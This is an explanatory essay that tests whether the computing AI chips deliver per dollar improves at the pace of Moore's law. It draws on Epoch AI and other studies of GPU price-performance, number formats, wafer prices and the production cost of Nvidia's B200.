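# Whether AI chip prices follow Moore's law, and whether AI is a small share of chip demand

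## The two assumptions and the terms they use

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that companies build or sell mainly to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A model's capability depends heavily on how much computation goes into training it, so people who forecast AI progress have to estimate how much computation developers will be able to afford. That depends on how much developers spend and how much computing each dollar buys. Many forecasters estimate the second using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

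Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat the price of hardware as a conversion function: dollars go in, arithmetic operations come out. In its simplest form,

computation (FLOP) = spending ($) × computation per dollar (FLOP per $)

where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition. Growth rates multiply in the same way. If a company doubles its spending in a year while a dollar comes to buy 41% more, the company ends up with about 2.8 times the computation.

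Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, known as Bio Anchors, is built around this product and a further factor for algorithmic progress (training methods that need fewer operations for the same result). According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a research series that analyzes the model, Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. A 2026 look back at the forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adds the length of the training run as another factor and puts the growth in training computation at 3.6-fold a year. If computation per dollar grew at the pace of Moore's law, it would contribute a factor of 1.4 a year, and more money and longer runs would have to contribute the remaining factor of about 2.5. Price is the smaller part while budgets are growing rapidly,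 but budgets cannot grow that way forever. Once they stop growing, most further gains on the hardware side would have to come from cheaper computing.

Even the smaller factor changes the cost a lot. The 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, in its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, estimates that the cluster of chips behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $500 million in 2022, and describes a hypothetical one with 10,000 times the computing power around 2030. The larger cluster would cost $5 trillion at unchanged prices, but the essay's figure is about $1 trillion because it assumes that computation per dollar improves by roughly 35% a year.

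A price path of this kind usually rests on two assumptions. The first is that computing per dollar keeps improving at about the pace of Moore's law. The second is that AI uses such a small share of the world's chipmaking capacity that its demand can grow for years without disturbing that trend. This second assumption is needed because a rush of AI companies into the chip market could otherwise bid prices up.

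*Situational Awareness* provides a basis for the second assumption. It says AI chips were likely less than 10% of the leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of them, which left plenty of room to grow. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a lower figure. He estimated that AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two newest production lines in 2023, when those lines reportedly sometimes ran at 70% of capacity, and he concluded that this stage of manufacturing was very unlikely to hold AI back for three years. His table shows the cost of owning one H100's worth of computing power (the H100 is Nvidia's flagship of 2022) falling from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, so computing power per dollar rises about 35% a year.

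Both authors were mainly arguing about whether enough chips would exist. The claim about price needs a further argument, because buyers can get more chips and still pay more for each one. *Situational Awareness* allows for this, warning that GPUs might become more expensive as supply tightens. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* applies the small-share assumption to a slump, reasoning that a fall in AI chip sales would have little effect on manufacturers because the chips use so little of their capacity.

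### What Moore's law covers

Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, started from the cost per component. Adding components to a circuit spread the cost of the package over more of them, but beyond a certain number, defects pushed the cost per component back up. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components per circuit that year. He observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970, so his prediction concerned cost as well as the number of components.

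But the cost forecast leaned on a peculiarity of the 1960s. As the economist Kenneth Flamm explains in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), packaging then dominated the cost of a chip and Moore took it to be constant per chip, so more components meant cheaper components almost automatically. By 1975 most of the cost had moved into processing the silicon. That year Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and this is the standard version today. (The popular figure of 18 months is not his. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him denying that he ever gave it.)

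To get from a count of transistors to a price, Flamm uses an identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing each unit of silicon area × area of the chip ÷ transistors on the chip

Moore's law covers only the last term. A chip could hold four times as many transistors by being much larger, and each transistor might then cost more than before. Flamm fills in the other terms with rough historical values: over three years, the transistor count quadruples, the chip's area doubles, and the cost of processing a given area of good silicon stays the same. Cost per transistor then halves in three years, a fall of 21% a year. The real, quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30% a year between 1974 and 1995, much faster than this derivation implies. To get from costs to prices, Flamm assumes that prices roughly follow costs in the long run, but this doesn't determine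 what a seller can charge during a shortage.

The second gap is between transistor counts and speed. Designers can use extra transistors for memory or more processing cores, and *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that the speed of ordinary processors stopped keeping up with transistor counts around 2005. Specialised designs such as GPUs, however, have gained speed faster than transistor counts alone would allow.

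People nevertheless often use "Moore's law" for the price of computing. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, records the name "price-performance Moore's Law" for this usage and notes that people have used it to guess when the hardware for an AI mind would become cheap. Whether price-performance follows such a law has to be measured, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* did find that it doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically use.

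A doubling time of T years means growth by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. For two years that is the square root of 2, about 1.41, or 41% a year. It is not 50%, because the second year's gain builds on the first. The cost of a fixed amount of computing meanwhile falls by 29% a year, since 1 ÷ 1.41 is 0.71. Small differences in T add up quickly:

| Doubling time | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Yearly fall in the cost of fixed computing | Gain over ten years |
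| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months (popular version of Moore's law) | 59% | 37% | 102-fold |
| 2 years (standard version) | 41% | 29% | 32-fold |
| 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 32% | 24% | 16-fold |
| 3 years (Flamm's derivation, for transistors) | 26% | 21% | 10-fold |

### From blank wafer to data centre

The second assumption is about "capacity", and it is hard to judge without knowing how AI chips are made. Nvidia, for example, designs its Blackwell GPUs and sends the designs to TSMC, which starts with a wafer, a blank disc of silicon on which it makes many chips at once. Machines build up the circuits in layers, as many as a hundred in a modern chip. Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes this process as taking thousands of steps. Lithography machines print the patterns, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands,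 makes the equipment for this.

Each generation of this technology is called a process node. TSMC labels its nodes by a nominal size in nanometres, so N5 is the 5-nanometre process and N3 is the newer 3-nanometre one. Blackwell uses a variant of N5, and Dean expected its successor, Rubin, to move to N3. Processors made on the newest nodes are called advanced logic. TSMC tests the finished wafer and cuts out the working pieces, or dies. A Blackwell GPU contains two large processor dies side by side.

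Chipmaking capacity is usually measured in wafers, and AI's share depends on which wafers are counted. Creative Strategies' *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* estimates that AI chips took less than 0.2% of all wafers started in 2024. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate of just under 60% for AI's share of TSMC's N3 output in 2026. The first figure covers all wafers, most of which carry chips made on older nodes.

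An AI processor die needs fast memory to be useful. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and supply it with data. The stacks go to TSMC for packaging, which joins them and the processor dies into one working part. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), mounts the dies and the HBM on a shared base called an interposer, whose fine wiring connects them. The third generation of CoWoS, which entered volume production in 2026, has room for 12 HBM stacks on an interposer 5.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once (Taipei Times, 2026).

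An AI chip needs at least three kinds of capacity (advanced wafers, HBM and packaging), and output grows only as fast as whichever grows slowest. Spare wafers at TSMC do not help a chip designer who cannot get memory. Dean was confident about wafers but expected packaging and HBM to limit production.

The finished chip reaches a buyer weeks or months after manufacturers make its parts, as Epoch AI notes in the method for its supply estimates. The buyer is often a cloud company, which installs the chip in a server in a data centre with networking, cooling and power. *Situational Awareness* estimates that GPUs make up only about half the cost of a large cluster. The owner then runs its own models on the chips or rents them out by the hour.

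### Four prices

"The price of AI chips" can mean at least four things along this chain, and they need not move together.

The simplest measure is the price of a chip, which has been rising. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's flagship at $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). This sixfold increase doesn't show how the price of computing changed, because it doesn't account for how much computing each chip can do.

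The H100 does far more work, though, so forecasters use the price of a unit of computing speed, which is the price the first assumption concerns. They measure speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can do each second, and divide it by the purchase price to get price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 gives 17 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the P100. This ratio depends on the number formats used, because halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed. A fair comparison therefore requires stating the formats.

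The forecaster's identity uses total operations per dollar, but a chip's purchase price buys a number of operations per second for as long as the chip stays in use. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At $34,000, with three years of service and a third of the theoretical speed in practice (Cotra's figure for utilisation), it delivers roughly 9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity and the building. If owners kept it for five years, the figure would be two-thirds higher with no change in prices. Forecasters can therefore substitute operations per second per dollar for total operations per dollar only while service life and utilisation stay constant.

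Rental prices avoid part of this problem. The hourly charge for a chip in someone else's data centre covers the hardware, the power and the owner's profit, and *Transformative AI and Compute* recommends it as a proxy for the cost of computing. But it reflects what the chip is worth today, while the purchase price reflects what the buyer expects from several years of use. Rents can rise even when the chip itself has not changed. An interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast opens with the question of why an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago, which should not happen on a simple Moore's-law view. Rental and purchase prices also measure different costs. *Situational Awareness* objects to the common figure of $100 million for training GPT-4 because it counts only a few months' rent, when a company that wants one of the largest clusters generally has to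 pay to build it.

The last price is that of the model's output, which has fallen much faster than any hardware price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic forces all contributed. Training costs show how much factors other than hardware can matter. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Four years of Moore's law would have cut that to only about $250. A customer can therefore pay less every year for the same answer from an AI model while the chips that run it stay at the same price or even rise in price.

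## How much more computing a dollar buys each year

Researchers can test the first assumption, that computing per dollar improves at about the pace of Moore's law, against the chips that companies have actually sold. They plot each chip's speed per dollar against its release date and fit an exponential curve through the points:

ln(speed per dollar) = a + b × year

When speed per dollar grows by a steady percentage, its natural logarithm rises in a straight line. If the line's slope is b per year, speed per dollar grows by e^b − 1 each year and doubles every ln 2 ÷ b years. A slope of 0.35 therefore means growth of 42% a year and a doubling about every two years.

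Fitting the trend is routine, and the result depends much more on four choices made beforehand: which chips to include, which number format to measure their speed in, which price to use, and whether to correct for inflation. Published estimates of how long GPU computing per dollar takes to double range from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and a good part of that range comes from these choices.

### GPUs released from 2006 to 2021

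Epoch AI fitted such a curve to 470 models of GPU from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, using their speed in 32-bit arithmetic. It then repeated the fit on smaller groups:

| Group | Doubling time of speed per dollar | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| 91 GPUs with a known 16-bit speed, measured at 16 bits | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |
| 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
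| 57 GPUs with the best speed per dollar in their month | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |

The result for machine-learning GPUs is weak evidence for Moore's law, because the group is small and its interval is wide enough to include the 2.46-year doubling time of the whole set. Epoch also reasoned that if AI labs spent more over the years and moved up to better GPUs, the trend in the GPUs they used would be steeper than the trend in the hardware itself. It therefore called a two-year doubling too aggressive and settled on about 2.5 years, as Cotra had assumed.

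The number format made little difference in this dataset, but a large one in others. Epoch lists a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years at 16 bits if the GPU could use an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. A forecaster could have taken any of the three as the trend in GPU prices, though Epoch put little trust in the 1.8-year figure, which came from nine data points.

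### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

A curve through 470 models gives a card that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a best-seller. Epoch AI's 2026 series corrects this by weighting chips by their sales. It covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divides all the performance that companies sold by all the money that buyers spent:

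performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip i × units of chip i sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip i × units of chip i sold)

Here Σ means a sum over all the chips. The result is an average of the chips' individual figures, weighted by the money spent on each chip.

Epoch measures performance in this formula by Total Processing Performance rather than FLOP/s. Total Processing Performance, which also appears in US export rules, is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For example, a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second either way, so switching to numbers with fewer bits doesn't by itself raise the score.

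In the last quarter of 2025, the inputs looked like this:

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Spending in the quarter, billions of 2025 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 15.5 |
| GB300 (later Blackwell) | 2.33 | 32.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.6 |
| All others | 2.42 | 9.0 |

The weighted average is about 2.3, up from 0.9 at the start of 2023. Epoch's fit to the twelve quarterly averages gives growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 to 1.4 years. That range includes the two-year doubling of Moore's law, so the series doesn't prove that AI chips have outpaced it.

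The averages also rose unevenly. Until mid-2024 they rose by only 6% a year. The H100 and H200 made up 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch's price for them had fallen only from $30,000 to $28,000. After Blackwell arrived, the average roughly doubled in a year. By the end of 2025 the GB200 and GB300 made up 79% of spending, and the average rose only 2% or 3% in the last quarter.

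Because the record has so few steps, the growth rate depends on which of two legitimate methods is used to estimate it. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last, a 2.5-fold gain in two and three-quarter years. That is 40% a year, or a doubling about every 2.1 years, which roughly matches Moore's law. The fitted curve gives a rate somewhat above Moore's law because the long flat stretch pulls the curve's early part well below the actual starting value.

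Some of the change comes from shifts in which chips are sold. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of all spending at the end of 2024 and none a year later. Its disappearance raised average performance per dollar, even though no chip had become cheaper or faster.

The prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are not directly comparable with Nvidia's. Neither company sold its chips directly in this period, so Epoch uses what they paid their manufacturing partners, which is close to cost, whereas Nvidia's prices include its high margin. In the last quarter of 2025, Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of the performance, but an outside customer would probably have paid more for them. The method for TPUs in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the database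 behind the series, is due to change as Google begins selling them to customers such as Anthropic in 2026. The measured performance per dollar of TPUs could then fall even if the chips stay the same.

The series' most important limitation for judging whether AI demand raises prices is that it gives nearly every chip a single price. Epoch varies the price by year only for the H100 and H200. For the others, it estimates what buyers paid when the chip began shipping in volume, and it doesn't track later price cuts or spot prices. The series therefore records better chips replacing old ones, but it would barely show a scarcity premium on a chip already on the market.

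Of the four choices, whether to correct for inflation affects the growth rate least. Growth is 49% a year with the correction and 45% without it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which adjusts older Epoch data with the same consumer price index, acknowledges that the right correction isn't obvious, since the index captures what else the money could have bought and no index exists for AI goods. Forecasters need to treat inflation the same way in budgets and growth rates, because applying the corrected 49% rate to AI budgets projected in current dollars would overstate the computing those budgets buy.

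Epoch AI has not yet extended the series into 2026. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, still shows computing per dollar growing 49% a year and doubling every 1.7 years.

### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007

A longer record exists for a narrower set of chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. (Kenneth Flamm, whose derivation of prices from Moore's law appears above, is one of the team.) They fitted trends to the whole set and, separately, to 18 GPUs that were the fastest of their year. Dividing growth in speed by growth in price gives the growth in speed per dollar:

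| | All data-centre GPUs | Fastest GPU of each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in 16-bit speed | 62.3% a year (doubling in 1.43 years) | 68.7% a year (1.32 years) |
| Growth in launch price | 14.8% a year (5.0 years) | 22.7% a year (3.4 years) |
| Implied growth in speed per dollar | 41% a year (2.0 years) | 37% a year (2.2 years) |

In the team's fit for the whole set, speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. This differs slightly from the quotient in the table because the team found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. The fastest chips do a little worse per dollar because their prices have risen faster than their speed advantage.

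The two columns describe different chips, so their figures can't be combined. Pairing the 1.43-year doubling of speed from the first with the 22.7% price rise from the second would suggest that speed per dollar doubles in about 2.5 years, but that figure doesn't describe any actual group of GPUs.

These prices are in current dollars, so correcting for inflation would make the growth a few percentage points faster. The prices are also uncertain, because Nvidia typically announces no retail price for its top data-centre GPUs and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge that the launch price of such a chip is more theoretical than published. Epoch AI's hardware database, one of their sources, records list prices before bulk discounts. Leaving out these discounts would distort the growth rate only if the percentage discount changed over time.

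Epoch's earlier study of about 170 devices found that speed per dollar grew 30% a year at both 32 and 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues found nearly the same rate at 32 bits, 31%, but a faster one at 16 bits, 41%. They attribute the 16-bit gap to two of Epoch's choices. Epoch included many devices that few AI developers use, and it analyzed a GPU's general-purpose cores and its tensor cores separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues pooled them.

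Tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the work in an AI model. A first-generation tensor core could multiply two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and add a third in one clock cycle, completing 64 multiply-and-add steps. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that the 16-bit speed of ordinary cores grew by 36% a year, a trend that leaves out the additional gains from tensor cores.

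Chip prices from around the time tensor cores arrived show how much the cores matter. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a price trend to data-centre GPUs in the same Epoch database, using their full 16-bit speed, tensor cores included. They found that the price of a trillion operations per second (one TFLOP/s) falls by 30% a year. A dollar therefore buys 43% more each year, compared with the 30% more given above, and the doubling time is 1.9 years. Their data start with the P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores. At Epoch's price of $5,700 and a speed of 19 TFLOP/s, the P100 cost $300 per TFLOP/s. The V100 of 2017, the first with tensor cores, cost $92 per TFLOP/s.

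From the V100 to the B200, a Blackwell GPU of 2024, the price per TFLOP/s fell from $92 to $16, or about 22% a year. At that rate, speed per dollar doubles every 2.8 years. The comparison uses only two chips, and the B200's price is uncertain (Zheng and colleagues use $18 per TFLOP/s elsewhere in the paper). Even so, a large part of the apparent agreement with Moore's law at 16 bits comes from one design change that Nvidia can't repeat.

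### How much comes from smaller numbers

Chips store numbers in formats with a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, but only on chips with circuits built for the smaller format.

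Smaller number formats help explain the large gains in chip makers' presentations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a thousandfold gain in AI computing from 2016 to 2024, equivalent to doubling every 0.8 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this compares the P100's 19 TFLOP/s at 16 bits with a Blackwell chip's 20,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits. The Blackwell figure also relies on sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. Going from 16 bits to 4 should account for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, which leaves a gain of about 125-fold.

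Epoch's long-run comparison is between the P100 and the GB300. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times as much computing per dollar (the rounded figures give 36), or a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

The 200-fold gain is in bit-operations, so it should already exclude most of the benefit of smaller numbers. The specifications that Del Sozzo and colleagues give for the B300, the same generation of GPU without Nvidia's own central processor attached, make it possible to check. The last column uses Epoch's price ratio of 5.5:

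| Measure | P100 (2016) | B300 (2025) | Gain | Gain per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed at 16 bits | 19 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 118-fold | 22-fold |
| Speed at the smallest format | 19 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | 14,000 TFLOP/s (4-bit) | 737-fold | 134-fold |
| Trillions of bit-operations per second | 304 | 56,000 | 184-fold | 33-fold |
| Memory | 16 GB | 270 GB | 17-fold | 3.1-fold |

A plain count of operations rises 737-fold. Using numbers with fewer bits accounts for a factor of about six, and everything else accounts for the remaining 118. Counting bit-operations instead lowers the factor from using fewer bits to about 1.6. It stays above 1 because the B300 does 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, where one would expect twice as many.

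A dollar buys about 22 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as it did in 2016, which is a doubling every two years. Epoch's 37-fold gain applies only to software that can make full use of 4-bit numbers.

The same effect appears in Epoch's quarterly series, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending by the end of 2025. At 16 bits the GB300 has little or no advantage over the previous Blackwell chip (Zheng and colleagues rate the B200 at the same 2,250 TFLOP/s), yet in the series it has about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. Rating the GB300 at its 8-bit speed and repeating the fit on Epoch's quarterly table lowers the growth in performance per dollar from 49% to about 40% a year, which means doubling in roughly 2.1 years. The series' margin over Moore's law therefore depends on the GB300's 4-bit speed.

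Zheng and colleagues measured the contribution of smaller number formats across a longer line of chips. When they rated each GPU at the smallest format its tensor cores support, the price of computing fell by 41% a year instead of 30%, so the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by 69% a year instead of 43%. Smaller formats alone therefore added nearly a fifth to computing per dollar each year.

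This can't go on for long, because there are few bits left to remove. Nvidia has also shifted chip space from 64-bit arithmetic to AI arithmetic, so the 64-bit speed of its best GPUs has fallen since peaking with the H100 in 2022. Scientists who need 64-bit precision have seen none of the recent gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, because smaller formats and joining several dies into one GPU may soon bring diminishing returns.

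### Memory and whole systems

All these trends use peak speed, which a chip reaches only if data arrive fast enough. Memory has improved far more slowly. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size doubled every 3.3 years and bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read it, every 3.4 years.

The difference is much greater per dollar. Memory size per dollar grew by 9.0% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%, so the bandwidth a dollar buys doubles about every nine years. For the fastest GPU of each year, both figures were below 6%. The P100's memory delivered 732 gigabytes a second, and the highest figure in the dataset is 7,700. Bandwidth rose about tenfold over those nine years while the price rose 5.5-fold, so a dollar bought less than twice as much bandwidth but 22 times as much 16-bit computing.

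Which trend matters depends on the work. Training a large model keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while generating text often leaves them idle until data arrives. The cost of running models also depends on the connections between chips, which let a rack of GPUs share the work, so memory bandwidth alone doesn't show how that cost has changed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a new index from November 2026 that combines computing speed with memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure total capacity, not capacity per dollar, but they suggest that for some uses peak speed understates what the newest systems can do.

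Buyers also pay for much more than chips, and data on complete systems provide a partial check on the chip figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year. Their computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 32% a year and doubled in roughly 2.5 years, the same as Cotra's assumption and slower than Moore's law. Rounding in the two growth rates alone could put the doubling time anywhere between about 2.2 and 3 years. The data also stop in March 2025, before most of the Blackwell chips had shipped.

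## What a chip's price is made of

A dollar can buy more computing because engineers have designed a faster chip, because the chip has become cheaper to make, or because the seller has settled for less profit. Price trends lump these together. One way to pull them apart is to write speed per dollar as a product:

speed per $ = (speed ÷ chip area) × (chip area ÷ production cost) × (production cost ÷ selling price)

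Chip area means the area of the processor dies. Production cost is what a company like Nvidia pays to have the finished chip made, including memory and packaging. Area and production cost cancel out, leaving speed divided by price.

The first factor, speed per area, is the number of transistors per square millimetre times the speed designers get from each transistor. Moore's law covers only the number of transistors. The second factor depends largely on what TSMC and the memory makers charge, and the third on how much competition the seller faces.

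Nvidia's step from the H100 to the B200 shows how much the third factor can matter. Tom's Hardware cites a Raymond James analyst's estimates that an H100 costs about $3,100 to make and a B200 about $6,000. Nvidia's partners sold the H100 for $30,000 to $40,000 at the height of demand, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the same range for Blackwell. The table takes $35,000 as the price of both chips and 800 mm² as the area of each processor die, of which the H100 has one and the B200 two:

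| | H100 | B200 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit speed per mm² | 1.25 TFLOP/s | 1.41 TFLOP/s | × 1.13 |
| Die area per dollar of production cost | 0.26 mm² | 0.27 mm² | × 1.03 |
| Production cost as a share of price | 9% | 17% | × 1.94 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar of price | 0.029 TFLOP/s | 0.064 TFLOP/s | × 2.25 |

Speed per dollar more than doubled, and about four-fifths of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the third factor. Nvidia built the B200 with twice as much silicon and more than twice as much memory, but charged about the same. Speed per area rose only 13%, which is unsurprising because both chips use versions of the N5 node.

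The prices are approximate. If we use $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, the price in the quarterly series above, speed per dollar rises 1.9-fold instead, and the third factor still accounts for most of the increase. The jump in that series when Blackwell arrived is therefore weak evidence of progress in chipmaking.

### How much computing fits on a square millimetre

As manufacturing improves, each bit uses less space and energy on a chip, so designers can fit more processing into the same area (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026).

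Transistor counts can also grow without any gain in density. IEEE Spectrum expects AI to need a GPU with a trillion transistors within a decade, ten times as many as is typical today. Tenfold growth in ten years is 26% a year, or a doubling every three years, which is already slower than Moore's law. Nvidia's B200 reaches 208 billion transistors by joining two dies with 104 billion each. Joining two dies doubles both speed and area, so speed per area doesn't change. It is still worth doing because moving data within a chip takes far less energy than sending it between chips.

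Better designs can raise a chip's speed per unit of area without a new node. *Defying Moore* argues that chips made on an old 12-nanometre process can beat 7- and 5-nanometre chips at deep learning if they are specialised for it. The tensor cores and smaller number formats described above brought large gains this way, but designers can't keep repeating them.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

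Flamm's derivation of falling transistor costs assumed that processing a given area of good silicon always costs about the same, but buyers now pay more for wafers on each newer advanced node. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 and 2025 TSMC charged about $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer, $18,500 for a 4-nanometre wafer and $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. Prices have also risen on nodes that have been in production for years. TechPowerUp reported that 4-nanometre-class wafers would go from $18,000 to about $20,000, which for some customers meant 25% more than in early 2021. TSMC has since told customers to expect increases four years in a row from 2026, according to Wccftech.

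Whether transistors get cheaper on a new node depends on a simple comparison. If the price of a wafer rises faster than the number of transistors on it, each transistor costs more. For the move from 3 to 2 nanometres, Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* puts the gain in density at 15% to 23%. The wafer prices are less certain, because customers negotiate them privately. TrendForce relays two conflicting reports, one with a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000 and the other at $25,000 to $27,000. Both put a 2-nanometre wafer at roughly $30,000:

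| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Rise to $30,000 at 2 nm | Change in cost per transistor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 50% | up 22% to 30% |
| $25,000 | 20% | between 2% down and 4% up |
| $27,000 | 11% | down 3% to 10% |

Design & Reuse treats the 50% rise as the point where Moore's law stops making transistors cheaper. PhoneArena counters that cost per transistor won't rise if the increase is well below 50%. That threshold is too high, because by these density figures any increase above 23% makes transistors more expensive. PhoneArena says a rise in cost per transistor would be a first for a major node, but Live in the Future dates the reversal to the 28-nanometre node, several generations ago.

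Cost per transistor now seems roughly flat from one node to the next and could be rising. It may be worse on A16, TSMC's successor to its 2-nanometre node. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* mentions a rumoured price of $45,000 per A16 wafer.

### The bill for one B200

For an AI chip, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because the processor is one of the cheaper parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the breakdown below. The row for other parts is what remains of the total, and the last column assumes a price of $35,000, the middle of the reported range:

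| Item | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of selling price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| CoWoS packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Total production cost | $6,400 | 100% | 18% |
| Left for Nvidia | $28,600 | | 82% |

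Few of these inputs are public, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range and sampled from those ranges many times. In this model, a wafer costs $17,000, and about 60% of the large dies cut from it work. At $450 per working die, that implies about 38 working dies per wafer. Memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte. For packaging, Epoch started with TSMC's revenue, estimated how much of it came from Nvidia, and divided that amount by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs it expected Nvidia to ship.

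The cost of failed packages is the least certain item, at $420 to $1,700. When a package fails its test, Nvidia loses the dies and memory inside it. The central figure implies that about one package in five fails. gentic.news gives Epoch's range for the whole chip as $5,700 to $7,300, and the Raymond James estimate of $6,000 falls within it.

Packaging is expensive partly because it needs its own wafers. Epoch puts the price of a wafer for Blackwell's CoWoS variant at $17,000, the same as a wafer of the processors that go on top of it.

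The breakdown lets us estimate how a costly new node would affect the price of computing. Suppose Nvidia moved this chip to a node where wafers cost 50% more and hold 15% to 23% more transistors, and those transistors added as much speed without needing more memory. Production cost would rise by about $570, or 9%. If Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, the price would also rise by 9%, but each unit of computing would become 5% to 11% cheaper. This is because the extra speed would spread the cost of memory, packaging and profit over more operations, which would more than offset each transistor costing at least a fifth more.

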